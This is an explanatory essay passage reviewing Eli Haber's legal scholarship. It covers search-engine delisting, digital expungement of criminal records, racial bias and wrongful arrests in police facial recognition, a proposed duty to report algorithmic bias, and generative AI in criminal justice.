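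Governments also hand companies decisions that courts used to make. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that people could ask search engines to remove certain results about them. The case involved a Spanish man whose name still brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about his debts. Google then had to weigh the privacy of each person who asked against the public's interest in finding the page.

Haber (2016), in *Privatization of the Judiciary*, argues that the European rule made Google a kind of judge. Search engines already had a smaller role of this sort under copyright law, where they remove links after the owner complains. But copyright complaints mostly concern whether someone has infringed a right, while under the European rule a company must balance fundamental rights against each other. Haber opposes the arrangement. If legislators insist on it, he wants limits on the search engines'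 power, and transparency and oversight for both the procedure and the decisions.

Haber acknowledges that legislators turned to private companies partly because courts could not cope with so many disputes, so the choice is probably between different ways to supervise Google. Lee, in the UC Davis Law Review, proposed an oversight agency run jointly by public and private bodies, which could also settle conflicts when two search engines decide the same request differently. The agency would cost more than transparency rules, but it would give people somewhere to appeal.

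Early critics expected Google to remove too much because, as the Boston Bar Association's *Assessing the Right to Be Forgotten* pointed out, it risked liability if it wrongly refused a request but not if it wrongly granted one. Despite that incentive, Google reported in 2018 that it had removed only about 43% of the 2.4 million web addresses it had been asked to remove. That figure does not show whether the individual decisions were right, so Haber's demand for transparency about them still looks sensible. In 2019 the EU court also held that European law does not require Google to remove results worldwide, which reduced the global effect that had worried him.

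### Criminal records and crime online

Search results do particular damage to people with criminal records. Many American states let some of them expunge a record, meaning the state seals or destroys it, to make finding work and housing easier. In *Digital Expungement*, Haber (2018) argues that this no longer works because data brokers have already copied the record and continue to sell it. Mugshot websites, legal databases, social media and news archives may also have copies. Legislators had begun to regulate the brokers, but Haber thought these rules too weak and proposed a legal framework to make expungement effective online.

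This conflicts somewhat with his criticism of Google's role in Europe, since someone has to remove the online copies. But expungement is an easier case because the state has already decided that the person deserves a fresh start, so a company would not have to weigh privacy against the public interest from scratch.

In the United States, the main obstacle to removing criminal records from the internet is the First Amendment. Lageson (2017), in *Crime Data, the Internet, and Free Speech*, asks whether people have a right to post any criminal justice data, including arrests that never led to charges. Courts have been protective of news publishers. In *Martin v. Hearst* (2015), a woman sued newspapers that had kept accurate stories about her arrest online after Connecticut erased the record. She lost because the appeals court held that the state's erasure law did not make true stories false.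 Legislators could probably do more about background-check brokers than about newspapers. Murray, a law professor at Seton Hall University, expects even successful applicants to face an endless "game of whack-a-mole".

States have moved toward Haber's goal, though mostly by changing the official record. Few people apply for expungement when they have to do it themselves. In Michigan, only 6.5% of those eligible got one within five years. Some states have therefore made expungement automatic. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center, which tracks these laws, gives Delaware and Indiana as examples for certain cases that did not end in conviction. Automatic expungement may not remove private copies, however. Cipriano (2021), in *Online Criminal Records Impose 'Digital Punishment' on Millions*, describes a study of online data portals that supports Haber's argument. The study concluded that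 police records could stay freely available indefinitely despite automatic expungement.

The legal scholar Ravid has since written about news archives, which he thinks often harm people trying to rebuild their lives more than official records do. He proposes a right to have old crime stories removed from media sites. The same First Amendment objection would apply more strongly to this right, because the publisher is the press.

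Haber has also continued to write about crime and new technology. The University of Haifa lists two articles from 2024, *The Law of the Trojan Horse* in the UC Davis Law Review and *The Criminal Metaverse* in the Indiana Law Journal. "Metaverse" refers to shared virtual worlds that people enter as animated figures, or avatars. Criminal law can be hard to apply in these worlds. Assault, for example, usually requires physical contact or the threat of it, so a person who attacks someone else's avatar may cause real distress without committing assault.

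## Artificial intelligence in policing and criminal justice

Haber developed his concern about police searches for a suspect's voice into an article, *Racial Recognition* (2021). Recognition technology identifies people by face, voice, gait or another measurable trait. An officer supplies a photograph or recording of a suspect, and the software compares it with a database and returns a list of possible matches. Haber uses the term "racial recognition" for police use of this technology when the software, the data or the officers are racially biased. He writes about American law, focusing mostly on facial recognition and Black suspects.

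Haber starts with a history of police technology in five eras. The first three come from earlier writers, and he adds the last two.

| Era | Period | Typical technology |
|---|---|---|
| Political Era | 1840–1920 | Multi-shot pistols, telegraph and telephone taps |
| Professional Model Era | 1920–1970 | Crime laboratories, polygraphs, patrol cars, two-way radios |
| Community Policing Era | From the 1970s | Computer-assisted dispatch, 911 calls, tasers |
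| Digital Policing | From the early 1990s | Networked cameras, drones, predictive software, recognition technology |
| Autonomous Policing | Future | Robots that partly or fully enforce the law |

Haber thought Autonomous Policing might arrive within his readers' lifetimes, and he saw the automation of some armies as an early sign. He doubted that a permanent ban on recognition technology would last, partly because police have kept adopting new tools as they appeared.

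### How bias and error get in

According to Haber, bias can enter facial recognition in four places. The developers are mostly white men, and people tend to recognize faces of their own race more easily, so developers may build that weakness into the software. The photographs used to train it have also over-represented white men. The database that police search may consist largely of mugshots, which disproportionately show Black people. Officers' own bias may also affect whom they search for, where they put cameras and how they interpret the results.

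The size of the database matters too, because every comparison is another chance of a false positive, a match that names the wrong person. Suppose the suspect is not in the database at all, so that any match is wrong. The expected number of false positives is then the number of faces multiplied by the error rate per comparison. With invented but simple rates, that gives:

| Faces in the database | Wrong matches at 1 error in 100,000 | Wrong matches at 1 error in 10,000 |
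|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 million | 10 | 100 |
| 10 million | 100 | 1,000 |

If the software makes ten times as many errors for one group, the right-hand column, rather than the middle one, applies to a search for a suspect from that group. Police can set the software to accept only closer matches, but then it will miss more correct matches.

Haber suggests that databases scraped from the internet may be better for Black people than mugshot collections, because Black people are less represented online. That is doubtful. Such a database might narrow the disparity between groups, but it holds billions of images, so many more people of every race could become false positives.

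The error rates in the article are now out of date. The American Civil Liberties Union had used Amazon's software to compare members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, and the software had wrongly matched 28 members. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body that tests facial recognition software, had found more errors for Black, Asian and Native American people than for white people, and more for women than for men. Haber expected accuracy to improve, and it has, at least for the best software working on clear photographs.

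But Haber did not think accuracy would solve the problem. Officers who mostly search for Black suspects will mostly find Black suspects, and accurate software makes the resulting arrests look objective. Detroit's police reported that 97% of their facial recognition requests concerned Black people. Most of Detroit's residents are Black, but 97% is still well above their share of the population.

### Four amendments

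Haber then asks whether the US Constitution already restrains the police, and finds the four relevant amendments weak.

Police do not violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech merely by identifying someone at a protest, though people may stay away if they think police can identify them there. Someone who claims that police arrested them to punish their speech will generally lose if the police had probable cause.

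The Fourth Amendment, which governs searches and seizures, does little to stop police from searching a database for a person's face. People have little expectation of privacy in a face they show in public, and police can generally search photographs they obtained lawfully. The third-party doctrine removes protection from many photographs that companies hold. Courts also treat an officer's racial motives as irrelevant if the search was otherwise lawful.

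The Fifth Amendment guarantees equal protection against the federal government, and the Fourteenth guarantees it against the states. A plaintiff must prove both a discriminatory effect, which error statistics might help show, and a discriminatory purpose. Haber thinks few plaintiffs could prove purpose. It isn't enough that an officer knew the software made more mistakes about Black people and used it anyway. The officer may also have trusted the computer too much, a tendency known as automation bias. A plaintiff who proves a violation can still be denied damages because of qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they broke clearly established law.

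### A pause, a study and then rules

Haber therefore wants Congress to act in three stages:

1. Congress stops all government use of recognition technology, ends its funding and keeps matches out of criminal proceedings.
2. A single federal office studies whether the technology helps police to identify suspects, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm.
3. If they do, Congress allows police to identify suspects under strict rules.

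Those rules would require software to have low error rates that are equal across groups, and police to get a warrant for any search. Police would also have to disclose their use of the technology to the people they searched for, the courts and the public, and reveal the other candidates the software had suggested. Knowing about them could matter a great deal to a defendant, since a match looks much weaker once a jury learns that nine other people matched.

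The warrant may help less than Haber hopes. He leaves open how much evidence a judge should require. Police run these searches because they don't know who the suspect is, so they can't show probable cause against a named person. They could show that whoever is in the photograph probably committed a crime, which is often easy when the image comes from a shop's security camera. A warrant on those terms would stop police from identifying peaceful protesters, but it would do little about false positives. Even if error rates were equal across groups, a group that police searched for more often would still suffer more mistakes.

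All of this concerns identifying a suspect from an existing image or recording. Haber would ban live tracking, in which software identifies people as they pass a camera, because he thinks it defeats the purpose of constitutional rights. He would ban it even if the software had no racial bias. But he hesitates over emergencies. He finds it implausible that a country under terrorist attack would give up real-time searches, and he thinks a court could fairly easily grant a special warrant for a missing child. He wants Congress to write rules for such cases.

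Haber had already considered whether software can invade privacy when no person sees the data. In a short piece for Jotwell's *Ian Kerr*, a 2019 collection in memory of the Canadian law scholar, he endorsed Kerr's view that robots can diminish privacy without being conscious, because they can form reliable beliefs about people and act on them in ways that affect those people's opportunities. By that reasoning, police could not defend live tracking by saying that officers only look at the matches.

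The philosopher Evan Selinger and the law scholar Woodrow Hartzog go further and propose a ban on facial recognition that would also cover private companies. They argue against waiting for the Supreme Court to update its privacy rulings, because the technology could be everywhere by then. Haber shares their fear but replies that governments can do little to get rid of a technology that is already in use and has obvious economic value. He also thinks a democracy can let police identify suspects without becoming a surveillance state.

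The first part of his reply is hard to reconcile with his own proposal, because if Congress can stop every government use during a study, it can presumably keep the ban afterward. His better argument is that a permanent ban would give up benefits such as finding trafficking victims and missing children, even if the errors were fixed. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) gives the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, which considers the technology too dangerous in police hands even if it is fully accurate. Haber agrees that accuracy is not enough but thinks warrants, disclosure and sanctions could deal with much of the remaining misuse, though that depends on whether police follow the rules.

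### Wrongful arrests since 2021

Congress did not pass the moratorium. Haber had hoped that companies would slow the technology down in the meantime, as some had started to do. Within four days in June 2020, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon barred police from using its software for a year, and Microsoft announced a similar halt. Haber warned that these companies were a small part of a crowded market, and police continued to use the technology.

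In 2021 Haber cited two Black men whom facial recognition software had misidentified, one of whom spent 30 hours in custody in Detroit. A June 2026 CBS News report, *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, refers to more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years. The true number may well be higher, because suspects cannot blame a facial recognition search that police never tell them about. An error rate cannot be calculated from these arrests without knowing how many searches police ran.

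In the recent cases, the main complaint is that police treated a facial recognition match as proof. A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail is suing over a false match, alleging that police in North Dakota had no other evidence to support it (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026). McConvey makes the same criticism of Florida police in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026), saying they treated possible matches as probable cause instead of investigating further.

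ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed that he had not been at the bank. On November 6, 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective and denied the detective qualified immunity at this stage. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

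Haber's account of the Fourth Amendment dealt mostly with the search of the database. The amendment also covers seizures, including arrests, and someone suing over a false arrest does not have to prove racial bias. It may therefore protect people better than he expected, though only after they have been jailed. The ruling is also an early decision by one trial judge and does not bind other courts.

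According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police already had a policy of treating matches only as leads. If the detective ignored it, a better policy would not have helped Osorio. This supports Haber's demand for enforceable sanctions against officers and agencies that break the rules.

### A duty to report bias

Haber's next proposal concerned the companies that make such software. When they discover bias in an algorithm, they usually fix it without telling anyone. In *Bias Notification Duty* (2024), Haber and Shai Stern, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argue that society then loses a chance to learn where the bias came from.

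Their example is a programmer who tests a new image search engine with the word "pilot" and gets mostly men. She adjusts the software to show a mixture of people, and most users would welcome the change. But the original results may have reflected discrimination by airlines, recruitment from the armed forces, or something harmless. Nobody will investigate the cause, because only the programmer knows what the original results were.

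The duty would require her or her company to report the finding to a public body similar to the Federal Trade Commission. The body would study the cause and effects, then notify the people harmed by the bias, other companies with similar software or data, researchers and the public. It would also tell the company how and when to fix the problem.

Haber and Stern admit that companies would have little incentive to share sensitive data, that the duty would face legal and market barriers, and that technology companies would object to it. They want companies to be able to disclose bias without fear of liability. This makes sense, because a duty that starts with discovery would otherwise reward companies for not looking. But it could also leave someone who is told that an algorithm cost them a job with no one to sue. The body's control over repairs could also do harm if the body acted slowly.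 A company that found its facial recognition software misidentifying Black women should probably fix it that day and keep a record of the original fault for the investigators.

### Generative AI from policing to prison

Two of Haber's other works on AI are practical guides rather than legal proposals. One is the 2019 report on AI in the public sector for the UN commission ESCAP. It may be connected to ESCAP's *Artificial Intelligence in the Delivery of Public Services Report*, a joint publication with Google that collects case studies from health, justice, agriculture and other fields. The other is *Using AI in Academic Writing and Research* (2025), which the University of Haifa lists as *Academic AI*. In it, Haber, Jemielniak and colleagues cover the use of AI in writing, research, grant proposals and teaching, and the ethics of that use.

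Haber's five-year project RecodingJustice, funded by a European grant of about €2 million, is about generative AI in criminal law. Recognition technology does one job, mostly for police, whereas a chatbot can help with almost any document in a criminal case and is available to anyone with a phone. CORDIS's *How generative AI is changing criminal justice*, the EU's public entry for the project, sets out a plan to study the whole process, from policing and investigation through trial to prison and rehabilitation. Police might use AI to draft reports, lawyers to write arguments, judges to get guidance on sentencing, and prison or rehabilitation staff to write release plans.

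Haber will study official and informal uses of AI in Brazil, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States. Official uses are those an institution has adopted, such as a report-writing tool that a police force buys. In informal uses, a practitioner uses a chatbot without the institution's involvement, perhaps without telling anyone. Haber thinks that official uses are inadequately regulated and that informal ones often go completely unnoticed.

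Haber expects the familiar problems of bias, opacity and weak accountability, and adds two that he associates with generative AI: large-scale manipulation and hallucination, in which a system makes up facts or sources. For example, a chatbot might add a detail to a police report that no witness mentioned. A prosecutor could rely on that detail, and a judge might read it months later without knowing its source.

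A comparison of countries could show where an error in a police report is most likely to go uncorrected. Dutch judges rely heavily on the written case file, so the error might end up in the judgment. In an American trial, the defense can question the officer who signed the report, but most American cases end in a guilty plea without a trial. Brazil's courts already use a lot of AI. *Courting AI* (2026) reports that the Brazilian judiciary has announced over 100 AI initiatives in recent years, including systems that identify the legal claims in a case and others that predict whether the parties will settle.

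Researchers in Britain have done similar work for one jurisdiction, England and Wales. Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026) reports 70 AI tools in its criminal justice system, of which 27 were in use and about 34 were in trials or pilots. Most of the activity was in policing and investigation. The count includes older kinds of AI, such as facial recognition, as well as generative AI. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 policing tasks that language models could perform in the same system, along with 17 risks.

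The Northumbria team also interviewed police officers, officials, lawyers and vendors between May 2025 and January 2026. They found that human review of AI output, the usual safeguard, often existed in name only. They also warned that people may stop checking a tool once it is nearly always right, which makes its rare mistakes harder to catch.

That kind of evidence would have strengthened *Racial Recognition*, in which Haber had to leave it to a federal study to determine whether the technology helped police. With RecodingJustice he can collect some of the evidence himself, though on a different technology. So far CORDIS describes the project's aims and methods but no findings.

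Haber's budget will limit how much he can cover. The British mapping was part of a four-year, £4.2 million project involving six universities, and it covered one jurisdiction. Haber has less than half that amount for four countries. He plans case studies, which can show how a practice works in a particular court or police force but not how common it is. Informal uses will be hardest to study, since an officer who pastes case notes into a chatbot against the rules has little reason to tell a researcher.
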